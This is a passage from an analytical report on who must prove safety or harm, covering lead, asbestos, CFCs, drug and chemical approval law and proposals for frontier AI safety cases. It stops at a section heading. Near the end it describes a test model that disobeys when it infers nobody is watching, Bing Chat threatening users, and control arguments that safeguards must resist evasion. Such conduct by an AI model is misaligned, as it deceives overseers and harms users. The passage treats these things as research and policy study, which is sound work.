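McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost about 824 million IQ points to lead, an average of 2.6 per person. They used blood samples that federal surveys took from 11,616 young children between 1976 and 2016. For 1940 to 1975, when no national figures existed, they estimated children's blood lead from the amount of leaded gasoline sold each year, using the relationship between the two from 1976 to 1993. They then sorted people into seven bands by childhood blood lead, multiplied the number in each band by the IQ loss that an earlier international analysis had found at that level, and added up the results.

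People born between 1951 and 1980 lost the most IQ points. Those born from 1966 to 1970 lost an average of 5.9, and nearly all of them had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood as children. In the late 1970s, Black children aged three to five averaged 20.8 micrograms per decilitre, compared with 14.9 for white children.

The 824 million IQ points include losses from all sources of lead, because a blood sample does not show where the lead came from. Gasoline was the largest source for most of the period, but its share of the IQ loss is probably smaller than its share of the lead, because the first few micrograms do the most damage per microgram. If gasoline supplied half of a child's lead, removing it would have prevented less than half of the IQ loss. Americans probably still lost hundreds of millions of IQ points to leaded gasoline.

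The estimate has other weaknesses. It assumes gasoline sales predicted blood lead as accurately in 1950 as in 1980, although lead from earlier years may have built up in city soil. The researchers estimated that 170 million people, give or take 2.8 million, had more than 5 micrograms as children, but they reported the IQ total to the last digit with no margin of error. The total also leaves out everyone who had died by 2015. Blood tests can miss long-term exposure that would show up in bone, which probably makes the estimate too low.

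Lost IQ is only one of the harms. Duke Today's *20th century lead exposure damaged American mental health* (2024) reports that the same researchers later used this method to estimate lead's effect on mental illness. Earlier studies, based on smaller IQ losses, estimated that the US economy lost $165 billion to $319 billion in wages.

### Asbestos deaths

Asbestos at work caused about 231,000 cancer deaths worldwide in 2023, according to Girardi, Brauer and colleagues (2026), in *Burden of cancer attributable to occupational asbestos exposure in the Americas, 1990–2023*. The figure comes from the Global Burden of Disease study, a large international project that estimates the causes of death and illness. Few countries know how much asbestos their workers breathed, so the project infers it from mesothelioma, which has hardly any other cause. It calculates

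exposure = (M − N) ÷ (M* − N),

where M is a country's death rate from mesothelioma, N is the rate in people without exposure and M* is the rate in a heavily exposed group. A result of 0 means no exposure, and 1 means that the whole country was as exposed as the heavily exposed group. The researchers combine this measure with the known effect of asbestos on the risk of lung, laryngeal and ovarian cancer to estimate how many of those deaths it caused.

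Most of the deaths are from lung cancer, and their number is much less certain than the number from mesothelioma. *Global burden of lung cancer attributable to occupational asbestos exposure* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which uses the project's previous edition, reports 189,400 such deaths in 2021, with a range of 132,320 to 244,500. Smoking multiplies the risk from asbestos, so many of these people might have lived if they had avoided either smoking or asbestos.

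Official estimates of deaths from asbestos have roughly doubled in 20 years. The International Labour Organization's 2006 estimate was 100,000 deaths a year, according to *Global Asbestos Mortality* (2025), a list of such figures from a campaign group, the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Asbestos* (2024) gives more than 200,000. Most of this increase seems to come from better methods. By the newer method, asbestos was already causing about 125,000 deaths a year from lung cancer alone in 1990.

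Anyone old enough to work with asbestos before Merewether and Price published their report in 1930 would have been over 100 in 2023. Almost all the people who died of asbestos disease that year had therefore breathed the dust after the British government had documented the danger. Deaths will also continue long after the last sale. Huang and colleagues found that in 50 countries with complete bans, lung cancer deaths from asbestos began to fall only about 25 years after a ban. They did not separate the effect of the bans from that of changes in smoking, but a delay this long fits what doctors know about the disease.

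### The ozone layer without controls

The largest losses from CFCs have occurred only in a simulation. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, modelled a world in which nobody had noticed the danger and production of ozone-depleting substances grew by 3 percent a year from 1974. Their model calculated chemistry, temperature and winds together, because losing ozone cools the stratosphere and changes its circulation, which affects the remaining ozone.

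In the simulation, the world loses 17 percent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065, compared with 1980. In the 2050s the air above the tropics becomes cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole, and nearly all the ozone in the lower stratosphere there disappears within six years. By 2065 a fair-skinned person in the northern mid-latitudes burns in about 5 minutes of midsummer noon sun instead of 15, and DNA-damaging ultraviolet radiation is about 550 percent stronger than in 1980.

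The result depends much more on the assumed growth in production than on the choice of model, since a simpler model gave similar losses after 2000. At 3 percent a year, production in 2065 is almost 15 times that of 1974 (1.03⁹¹ = 14.7). Production had grown faster than that before 1974, by 12 to 17 percent a year, but it then stayed below its 1974 peak for almost a decade. In the model, ozone falls roughly in proportion to the chlorine in the stratosphere, so slower growth would have postponed the losses.

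The simulation estimates the harm from never restricting CFCs, which is far greater than the harm from waiting for proof. Even Kehoe's standard would have allowed restrictions once someone had shown an actual hazard, and the Ozone Trends Panel reported measured ozone losses in 1988. Waiting until then would have put more CFCs into the air and delayed the ozone layer's recovery, but it would not have destroyed two-thirds of the layer.

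### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of precaution have compiled long lists of regulations they consider needless. Hansen and Tickner collected 88 such claims for *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter published by the European Environment Agency in 2013, and checked them against later scientific reviews. They found four false positives, which they defined as cases where a regulator had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the suspected risk did not exist.

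| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulator had acted | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| The critics had defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The real problem was a trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

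The 88 alleged false alarms included asbestos in schools and the destruction of the ozone layer, both of which Hansen and Tickner classed as real risks. They classed another, the taconite pollution at issue in the *Reserve Mining* case, as a risk that critics had defined too narrowly.

Only two of the four false positives involved restrictions on a product. In 1977 the United States required a warning label on saccharin because the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats, but most scientists later concluded that it does not do so in people. The Food and Drug Administration stopped approving new uses of food irradiation in the late 1960s because animal studies had found apparent harm. It resumed approvals in the 1980s. In the other two, the government prepared for disasters that did not happen. The Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn in 1971 because it expected a plant disease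 to ruin much of the harvest, and in 1976 the government began a campaign to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu.

The swine flu programme was the only one of the four with known deaths. About 40 million people received the vaccine, and by mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The programme cost more than $120 million, and settlements and legal expenses added roughly $100 million. One adviser had suggested storing the vaccine until a pandemic looked more likely, but the advisory committee never properly discussed this. The case supports Sunstein's point that precautions have their own risks, but it is weaker evidence for selling new products without testing, because the harm came from giving a new product to millions of people in a hurry.

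The false alarm over food irradiation caused mainly economic losses. The Department of Agriculture estimated that irradiating a tenth of US poultry would save up to $50 million a year by preventing food poisoning. Hansen and Tickner thought better hygiene could achieve much the same, and argued that in general a false alarm does less harm when the restricted product has alternatives.

Hansen and Tickner concluded that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives. Their count depends heavily on their definition, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who says a restriction was needless, so none of the 32 unresolved cases counts as a false positive. If regulators had acted in all 32 and half of the suspected risks turned out not to exist, there would be 20 false positives among the 64 cases that were real, unresolved or false, or 31 percent.

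The definition also excludes expensive rules against small but real risks, such as the EPA's ban on asbestos shingles. Vaccination rates in Britain fell during the MMR scare, but the definition excludes that case too because no regulator restricted the vaccine. Hansen and Tickner acknowledged that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published the full list so others could try.

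### Predicted and actual costs

A restriction can also look like a mistake in advance because its predicted cost is too high. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compared the predicted and actual costs of 25 environmental and workplace rules. The predictions were too high for 12 rules and too low for six. One reason for the overestimates was that companies found cheaper ways to comply than expected. Another was that rules often reduced pollution by less than planned, which lowered the cost but probably also the benefit.

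According to *Presume Much*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, later reviews by the research institute Resources for the Future found that regulators had overestimated the benefits of ten out of 22 rules or requirements by at least 25 percent and underestimated those of six. If regulators overestimate both costs and benefits, the comparison between them may still be about right.

The evidence is also thin. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, examined studies of 13 major EPA rules and found that only a few contained much information about total cost, and that all had gaps in their data. Ackerman, of Tufts University, notes that the White House's Office of Management and Budget has claimed that underestimates of cost are more common than overestimates. A regulator has some reason to discount a high cost forecast, but not to assume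 that compliance will be cheap.

Forecasts by interested parties can vary widely. The American Prospect describes a dispute over EPA rules in the 1990s that the agency expected to cost $6 billion to $8 billion. A White House economic adviser put the cost at $60 billion, a figure that became popular with industry. *The High Cost Of Cool*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, predicted that phasing out CFCs would cost $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over a decade for refrigeration and air conditioning in the United States. Even the higher figure is about $10 billion a year, or less than $40 per American. That would have been a large bill for the industry, but small compared with the damage in Newman and colleagues' simulation.

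### Why these three cases are famous

Lead, CFCs and asbestos are well known because the early warnings about them were right. Historians have little reason to write about false alarms. Even if only five out of 100 warnings were right, most of the books would be about those five, and a reader could easily conclude that regulators should always heed early warnings.

The European Environment Agency's first volume of case studies, published in 2001, contained only false negatives. Its editors invited industry representatives to suggest cases of needless precaution but received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner wrote their review to fill this gap, but most of their 88 cases came from a few authors who were looking for overregulation. Neither collection is a representative sample of regulatory decisions, so they can't show how often a new warning is right.

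The same bias affects the size of the harm and the length of the wait. A hazard that researchers confirm in two years, before many people are exposed, does not become a famous case, so the half-century wait for restrictions on TEL is probably unusual. Some errors in both directions are missing from the record. Nobody can list the products that companies never developed because they expected a long fight for approval, or the illnesses whose chemical cause nobody has found.

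The three cases show how much harm a product can do, and how long proof can take, when a warning is right. A regulator deciding about a new product also needs to estimate how likely the warning is to be right, and that estimate has to come from evidence about the product itself.

### A simple model of the two errors

The following model, with invented numbers, illustrates how these quantities fit together. Let p be the probability that a new product is harmful. If it is, each year of sales does harm h, after subtracting the product's benefits, and proving the harm takes Tₕ years. If the product is safe, each year off the market loses a benefit c, and showing that it is safe takes Tₛ years. The expected costs of the two defaults are

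selling until someone proves harm: p × h × Tₕ
withholding until someone shows safety: (1 − p) × c × Tₛ

They are equal when

p = (c × Tₛ) ÷ (h × Tₕ + c × Tₛ).

Above this break-even probability, withholding the product has the lower expected loss. Suppose a harmful product does ten times as much damage each year as a safe one does good, so that h = 10 and c = 1.

| Years to prove harm (Tₕ) | Years to show safety (Tₛ) | Break-even probability of harm |
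|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 9% |
| 40 | 5 | 1.2% |
| 5 | 40 | 44% |
| 5 | 100 | 67% |

If harm and safety take equally long to show, a 9 percent chance of harm is enough to justify withholding the product. If harm takes 40 years to show and safety only five, as might be true of a slow poison with a good early test, a 1.2 percent chance is enough. When safety takes much longer to show than harm, it takes a higher chance of harm to justify withholding. If nobody can ever show safety, the loss from withholding a safe product grows without limit, and selling is better unless harm is certain. This matters for frontier AI because researchers disagree about whether developers can show that it is safe at all.

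In the model, the right standard of proof also depends on how bad each error is relative to the other. Requiring proof that harm is more likely than not makes sense only if the two errors are equally bad, that is, if h × Tₕ = c × Tₛ. Requiring 95 percent certainty of harm makes sense only if wrongly withholding the product is 19 times as bad as wrongly selling it. Kehoe asked for something close to certainty without arguing that the errors were so unequal. Judge Wright's rule in the lead case follows the same logic as the model, since it allows action at a lower probability when the harm is greater.

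The 10 to 1 ratio of h to c is high for many products, which favors precaution. The EPA's 1985 lead analysis implies a ratio of about 12 to 1, but only about 2 to 1 without the uncertain benefits for blood pressure. At 2 to 1, the break-even probability in the second row of the table rises from 1.2 to about 6 percent, still far below the "more likely than not" standard. In 1925, a regulator who knew that lead was poisonous and accumulates in the body could reasonably have put the chance of harm to the public above 6 percent.

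Tₕ and Tₛ depend on the default, because the default affects who wants quick answers. While a product is on sale, its maker earns money for as long as the question stays open, and the people who may be harmed want it settled. If the product is off the market, delay loses the maker money. The official study of leaded gasoline took only months while sales were suspended, and nobody scheduled another after sales resumed.

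However, a company that is losing sales has a reason to prefer tests that are quick and easy to pass, so its haste may not produce good research. Regulators may also have little reason to hurry, because the public will blame them for approving a harmful product but may never notice the loss of a useful one. Critics have made this complaint about drug approval for decades.

The model leaves out harm that continues after sales stop. If it lasts another 25 years, as asbestos deaths do, Tₕ in the second row effectively rises from 40 to 65 years and the break-even probability falls to about 0.8 percent. Some harm is permanent. Ending sales of leaded gasoline does not restore the IQ points that adults lost as children. If the harm could destroy the society itself, no one could correct the mistake later, and a yearly average describes such harm poorly.

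The model also assumes that each kind of research gives the right answer, that a substitute does no harm and that the yearly figures stay constant. But h usually grows with sales, which favours acting early, while c may fall as engineers develop alternatives. Some evidence appears only when people use a product, as Francis Patterson argued at the 1925 conference, so withholding the product completely can lengthen Tₛ.

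The most important omission is a partial restriction. Suppose the government allows a product only for certain uses, which prevents four-fifths of the harm if the product is dangerous and loses a fifth of the benefit if it is safe. With h = 10, c = 1 and equal research times, the partial restriction has the lowest expected loss when the probability of harm is between about 2.4 and 29 percent. Unrestricted sale is best below that range, and a complete halt is best above it.

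## Later laws that make the maker show safety first

From 1938 on, legislators required makers of drugs, fuel additives and chemicals to produce evidence before selling them. How well this worked depended partly on what happened if the regulator missed its deadline for a decision.

| Rule | What the maker had to provide | Time limit | If the regulator did not act |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drugs, 1938 | Tests showing safety | 60 days, extendable to 180 | Sale could begin |
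| US drugs, 1962 | Evidence of safety, and "substantial evidence" of effectiveness | 180 days | No sale |
| US fuel additives, 1977 | Proof that emission controls would not fail | 180 days | Sale could begin |
| US chemicals, 1976 | Notice and any existing data | 90 days, extendable to 180 | Manufacture could begin |
| US substitutes for CFCs, 1994 | Notice and data on risks | 90 days | Sale could begin |
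| EU chemicals (REACH), 2007 | A complete file of data, depending on tonnage | 3 weeks | Sale could begin |
| US chemicals, 2016 | Notice and enough data for the EPA to make a finding on risk | 90 days, extendable to 180 | No manufacture |

Under five of these seven rules, a product could go on sale if nobody objected in time. The maker had the burden of production, but in practice the government had to find a reason to block the product. Only the 1962 drug law and the 2016 chemicals law kept a product off the market until the government had made a decision.

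### Drug approval

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company dissolved an antibacterial drug, sulfanilamide, in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent. The company tested the mixture's flavour but not its toxicity, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring makers to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, but a maker's application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

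In September 1960 the company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, could not show that it was dangerous, but she thought the safety data inadequate. Each time she found the application incomplete, the company had to resubmit it and the 60 days began again. A less stubborn reviewer might have let the 60 days run out, and the company could then have sold the drug. Kelsey was still asking for data in November 1961, when a German doctor linked the drug to missing or shortened limbs in babies. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide and about 17 in the United States, where the company had given doctors samples.

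The scandal helped pass the 1962 amendments, which ended automatic approval and required companies to show in controlled studies that a drug worked.

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of what this cost. An average of about 41 drugs with a new active ingredient reached the US market each year from 1951 to 1962, compared with 16 from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman predicted from the size of the drug market that the number would have stayed close to the old average without the law, so he attributed the whole drop to the law. He thought the law's benefit was small, because doctors would have learned from experience to stop prescribing useless drugs, and sales figures gave little evidence that they had been prescribing them. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug purchases.

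Critics replied that the number of new drugs had been falling since the end of the 1950s, and in other countries too. In 1978 the economists Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, where regulators had begun to check safety but did not yet require proof of effectiveness. During the 1960s, new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the British decline shows what would have happened anyway, the law halved the number of new drugs per dollar of American research. With the same research spending, about 32 new drugs a year would then have appeared without the law, not 41, and the law would have prevented 16 a year, not 25.

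Peltzman's estimate of the benefit looks weaker. The 1962 law also applied to drugs that the FDA had approved for safety alone between 1938 and 1962, and the agency asked the National Academy of Sciences to review them. By 1984 the FDA had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products, or 31 percent, ineffective. Many were combinations or rival versions of the same ingredient, so this figure is not directly comparable with Peltzman's. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that doctors had already stopped prescribing ineffective drugs.

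Even if Peltzman's estimate is right, it covers only the cost of requiring proof that drugs *work*. Drug makers have had to show safety since 1938, and the 41 new drugs a year he counted were introduced under that requirement.

Slow reviews were a separate problem. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for target dates for its decisions, and review times roughly halved by the end of the decade. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn as unsafe had caused the loss of at most 56,000. But that same year, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a target date had safety problems more often than other drugs.

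### MMT and the catalytic converter

After lead, Ethyl turned to a manganese compound, methylcyclopentadienyl manganese tricarbonyl (MMT). By 1977 about 40 percent of US unleaded gasoline contained it, and there were strong indications that it clogged catalytic converters. A House committee wrote of "the fallacy of waiting until an additive is already in widespread use", and Congress added section 211(f) to the Clean Air Act. This section banned additives that were not "substantially similar" to those in the fuel used to certify new cars, unless the maker got a waiver by establishing that its additive would not cause any emission control system to fail over the vehicle's life.

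The EPA admitted that no applicant could meet this standard taken literally, because it required "the proof of a negative proposition", that not a single vehicle would fail. The agency instead accepted tests on a sample of cars and asked whether the additive would make a statistically significant number fail. This defined "proof", which J. F. Cole had found undefined in the lead dispute, and Ethyl eventually met this test.

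Ethyl took 15 years to satisfy the EPA that its fuel additive MMT did not harm emission controls. The EPA refused waivers in 1978 and 1981. Ethyl then carried out what the agency called the most extensive test programme of any applicant. The EPA's own laboratory got contradictory results, which Ethyl showed were caused by contaminated fuel. In 1992 the agency refused again, relying on data from Ford. Ethyl rebutted the data with more tests, and the EPA accepted its case in November 1993.

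By then the agency was more worried about people. The body needs a little manganese from food, but inhaled manganese can damage the brain. In July 1994 the EPA refused the waiver because it saw "a reasonable basis for concern" about public health. The D.C. Circuit overturned the refusal in April 1995, holding that section 211(f) allowed the agency to consider only emission controls. Ethyl therefore had to prove that MMT was safe for catalytic converters, but not that it was safe for people. To restrict MMT on health grounds, the EPA would have to prove that it was dangerous, under the endangerment standard in section 211(c).

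A second safeguard failed because the EPA was late. In 1977 Congress had also told the agency to issue rules on health testing within a year. Makers of new additives would have to submit test results before registration, while additives already registered could stay on sale during testing. The EPA issued the rules in May 1994, almost 16 years after the deadline. In *Ethyl Corporation v. Browner* (1995), the D.C. Circuit ordered the EPA to treat MMT as registered from November 1993, when the agency should have granted the waiver. Because that date was before the rules came out, Ethyl could sell MMT before testing it.

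The health question is still open. The EPA says on a page updated in April 2026 that some people's expected exposure is close to the estimated safe level, so "a definitive conclusion about risk is impossible to reach". Ethyl's successor, Afton, carried out the studies the agency had required and completed its computer models in 2010. The EPA still says it will evaluate the results.

The EPA had expected refiners to put the additive MMT in much of the country's gasoline because it was cheap, but Minjares and Walsh (2009) report in *Methylcyclopentadienyl Manganese Tricarbonyl (MMT)* that a voluntary boycott had kept it to less than 1 percent of the supply by 2007. Minjares and Walsh wanted a ban unless new studies showed MMT to be safe for the most vulnerable people. They also found more than 30 studies of its effects on vehicles, almost all by people affiliated with car makers or with Ethyl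 and Afton, and each side's research tended to support its own position. In a 2002 study, seven of eight low-emission vehicles running on MMT exceeded their emission limits. These vehicles were built to stricter standards than the cars the EPA had assessed in 1993, so even a sound approval can become outdated.

Congress has since removed the automatic waiver. The U.S. Code now gives the EPA 270 days to grant or refuse a waiver, and the test is still whether emission controls will fail.

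### Substitutes for CFCs

In 1990, Congress regulated CFC substitutes without trying to define "safe". Under section 612 of the Clean Air Act, a company may not replace a CFC with a substance that may harm health or the environment if the EPA has identified an available alternative with a lower overall risk. This partly answers Sunstein's objection to precaution, because the EPA has to compare the risks of the options instead of looking at one alone.

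The Code of Federal Regulations' *Agency review of SNAP submissions* requires the EPA to consider a substitute's toxicity, flammability, effects on the atmosphere and ecosystems, cost and availability. The agency can approve the substitute, set conditions, limit it to uses for which nothing else works, or refuse it. The maker has 10 days to report critical new information that emerges during the review. But the same code's *Prohibitions* lets sales begin 90 days after the maker first submits its notice, while the EPA's 90-day review starts only when the agency has adequate data. A substitute can therefore reach the market before the EPA has finished, or even started, its review.

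Approval also proved hard to reverse. In 1994 the EPA accepted several hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, and companies adopted them widely. In 2015 the agency moved some HFCs to its list of prohibited substitutes. In *Mexichem Fluor, Inc. v. EPA* (2017), Judge Brett Kavanaugh held for the D.C. Circuit that the EPA could stop companies from switching from CFCs to HFCs, but could not make companies that had already switched replace their HFCs. The EPA had argued that a company "replaces" a CFC every time it uses the substitute. Kavanaugh thought this reading would give the agency power over the substitute indefinitely, and concluded that a company replaces a CFC only once.

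Congress gave the EPA separate authority over HFCs in 2020. In May 2026 the agency extended the compliance deadlines in one of the resulting rules and weakened its coverage, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *EPA Extends Compliance Deadlines and Weakens Coverage for HFC Regulations*.

The manufacturers were divided. Mexichem and Arkema, which made one of the restricted HFCs, brought the 2017 case. Honeywell and Chemours, which had taken over DuPont's refrigerant business, supported the EPA, and both sold newer refrigerants that could replace HFCs. A restriction can be profitable for a company that has a replacement ready to sell, as DuPont had found with CFCs.

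### New chemicals in the United States

Under the original TSCA, a company had to notify the EPA before making a new chemical but did not have to test it first. According to an EPA estimate published in 2005, only about 15 percent of notices included health or safety test data. The EPA's scientists had to predict a chemical's toxicity mainly by comparing it with similar molecules. If the agency did not object in time, production could start, so companies had little reason to test.

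Since 2016 the EPA has had to make an explicit finding about a new chemical's risk before anyone can manufacture it. If the agency misses its deadline, it must refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait for the finding.

Most companies have waited longer than the law intended. The GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported in 2023 that the EPA typically met its initial 90-day limit in less than 10 percent of the reviews it completed from 2017 to 2022. The main reason was a lack of resources, including staff. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell, summarising the GAO's work, reported that between 53 and 90 percent of the 1,163 reviews took 181 days or more. The firm's *Senate EPW Committee Examines Draft TSCA Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act* (2026) says that fees paid for only about a quarter of the new-chemicals programme and that the EPA's authority to collect them was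 due to expire in September 2026.

These delays protect older chemicals. Any company can make a substance already on the EPA's inventory unless a specific rule restricts it. The maker of a possibly safer replacement has to wait for approval while its competitors keep selling the old product.

A duty to provide data also depends on the company's honesty. According to the essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, DuPont's toxicologists found around 1961 that low doses of PFAS, a family of very persistent chemicals, seemed to enlarge rats' livers, and the company suppressed the evidence. TSCA later required companies to promptly report evidence of substantial risk. In 2005 DuPont agreed to a $16.5 million settlement of EPA claims that it had withheld such evidence about one PFAS chemical.

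### "No data, no market" in Europe

The European Union's REACH regulation, in force since 2007, covers existing chemicals as well as new ones. According to Linklaters' *Simplification of EU Chemicals Regulation*, companies that manufacture or import one tonne or more of a substance must register it. Companies had until 2010 to register the existing chemicals they sold in the largest quantities, along with some of the most hazardous ones, and until 2013 or 2018 to register those sold in smaller quantities. By the last deadline they had registered more than 20,000 substances. REACH made companies produce data on old chemicals without taking them all off the market at once.

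Much of the data companies submitted was poor, yet for years inadequate data could satisfy the "no data, no market" rule. The European Chemicals Agency has three weeks to check that a file is complete. This check does not cover whether the contents are correct, and the agency originally had to examine only 5 percent of files closely. It reported that about three-quarters of the files it checked in 2018 lacked important safety information. The share among all files is probably lower, because the agency often chooses files it suspects have problems. The EU later raised the minimum for close examination to 20 percent.

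Registration also leaves the burden of persuasion with the authorities, who must show an unacceptable risk before they can restrict most chemicals. REACH reverses this for a short list of very hazardous substances, which companies may use after a set date only with specific permission. In 2016 the European Commission allowed the continued use of two of these, both lead pigments for paint, although it was not certain that users had no suitable alternative. Sweden sued, and in 2019 the EU's General Court annulled the permission. The court held that the applicant had to show that there was no suitable alternative, and that it had not met this burden if any uncertainty remained.

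In 2020 the Commission announced a full revision of REACH. The National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reports that the Commission's internal scrutiny board rejected a first draft in September 2025. In April 2026, it reports, the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose the revision, saying that companies needed legal certainty. SCI's *EU REACH regulation* reports that the Commission will instead simplify the rules through committees and propose better enforcement against non-compliant products.

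### Tiered testing and provisional approval

Requiring every test for every product would delay many harmless ones. Tiered testing instead requires cheap evidence from everyone and expensive evidence only where the stakes or the early results justify it. REACH requires more data when a company's output of a chemical reaches 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. Tonnage is a crude guide to risk, since a small amount of a potent chemical can do a lot of harm. The EPA's 1994 rules for fuel additives begin with a search of existing research, continue with short animal tests if that research is inadequate, and end with tests designed for the particular additive. Makers also want to know when testing will be finished, and Ethyl complained that the EPA could change the second tier whenever it liked.

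Drug trials combine tiers of testing with limited permission to use the product. A company that has done its animal tests can begin trials in people after 30 days unless the FDA objects. If the FDA doesn't object, the company may run a small, supervised experiment but may not put the drug on general sale. Trials usually start with a few dozen volunteers, then move to hundreds and finally to thousands. This limited use answers Francis Patterson's 1925 objection that some evidence appears only when a product is in use.

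TSCA has a similar, faster review for chemicals made in small amounts, but they can be used only for the purposes the company has described. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews* reports that a backlog built up because the EPA had stopped distinguishing these applications from full ones. The agency now plans to treat them separately again. ChemLinked's *U.S. Senate Committee Examines Discussion Draft for TSCA Fee Reauthorization* (2026) describes a Senate draft that would create tiered reviews and use outside assessors. Beveridge & Diamond reported that nobody had formally introduced the draft by June 2026.

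Provisional approval lets a product onto the market before the evidence is complete. Since 1992 the FDA has approved some drugs for serious illnesses on early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, if the company promises a further trial to confirm that patients are better off. But once the drug is on sale, the company has less reason to hurry. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, this way in 2011. The confirming trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. Congress now lets the FDA require that the confirming trial be under way before approval. In the European Union, conditional approvals for medicines expire after a year unless the company applies to renew them and reports on the missing studies.

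## Arguments over who must prove what about frontier AI

Leading AI developers test their models for dangerous capabilities before release and publish some of the results. Researchers disagree about what should happen when those results are inconclusive. Some want developers to show that a model is acceptably safe before training or releasing it. Others want governments to have strong evidence of danger before imposing costly restrictions. A middle proposal would leave models on the market but make developers produce much more evidence about them.

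### A burden on developers

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies developing high-risk AI should have to present "a proactive case that their activities keep risks below acceptable thresholds". A regulator would name the risks and set the thresholds, and the developer would supply the evidence. In the paper's examples, a developer must show that the chance of AI-enabled biological weapons causing a major global security risk is below 1 in 100,000, and that the chance of an economic shock from automation is below 1 in 1,000.

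The proposal borrows from nuclear power, where the designers of a US reactor must show that serious damage to its core can be expected less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can watch a reactor for that long, so engineers calculate the figure from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. AI developers have no comparable failure rates. Wasil and colleagues would instead accept evidence from a model's outputs, internal workings and training, and evidence of good security and emergency planning.

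In one of their tests for evidence about internal workings, testers give the developer two models with identical outputs, one of which has learned to disobey when it infers that nobody is paying attention. The developer must tell them apart using only their internals. Wasil and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that research on model internals had not yet produced anything that would meaningfully strengthen a case for safety.

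The legal argument for placing this burden on developers is the rule of thumb that nobody should have to prove facts peculiarly within an opponent's knowledge. Developers hold the training data, the internal test results and the usage records. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) states that the leading companies have the fullest information about their models' capabilities and risks. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some of its users in 2023. Microsoft worked on a fix but never published a report on the problem.

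One answer, as in *Schaffer*, is for the government to make developers disclose what they know while keeping the burden of persuasion itself. But disclosure does not help with facts that nobody knows, such as how a model will behave in conditions its developer never tested. For those, the better argument for putting the burden on the developer is that it creates the risk, profits from it and is best placed to do the research.

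### What a safety case contains

The usual proposal for meeting this burden is a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. They illustrate these with an imaginary chatbot that anyone with a free account can use:

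- **Objective:** the chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below 1 in 10 million a year.
- **Argument:** the model lacks certain dangerous capabilities, so it could not cause such an event even if it tried.
- **Evidence:** test results, a report from outside testers, and expert advice on which capabilities matter.
- **Scope:** this model, with these safeguards and users. The developer needs a new safety case once the model has improved by more than a set margin, which allows for about a year of progress in how people prompt it and build software around it.

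Besides listing the tests it completed, the developer has to explain why passing them makes the risk acceptable. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe unless this explanation convinces them otherwise, so an open question counts against the developer.

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sort the possible arguments that an AI system is safe into four types. They expect developers to move from the first type towards the fourth as models become more capable.

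| Type of argument | Claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | Users may find methods that the testers missed |
| Control | The safeguards would stop it | The safeguards have to withstand the best attempts to get around them |
| Trustworthiness | It could cause a catastrophe but will not | It may behave well only under test, or fail on rare inputs |
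| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge it safe | Someone must first show that the advisers are trustworthy |

To make an inability argument, testers first think of ways the model could cause a catastrophe. They then design smaller tasks that the model would need to master before it could cause one in any of those ways, and the developer trains the model specifically on those tasks. If the model still fails at them, it probably could not cause a catastrophe in those ways either.

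### Whether anyone can show that a capable model is safe

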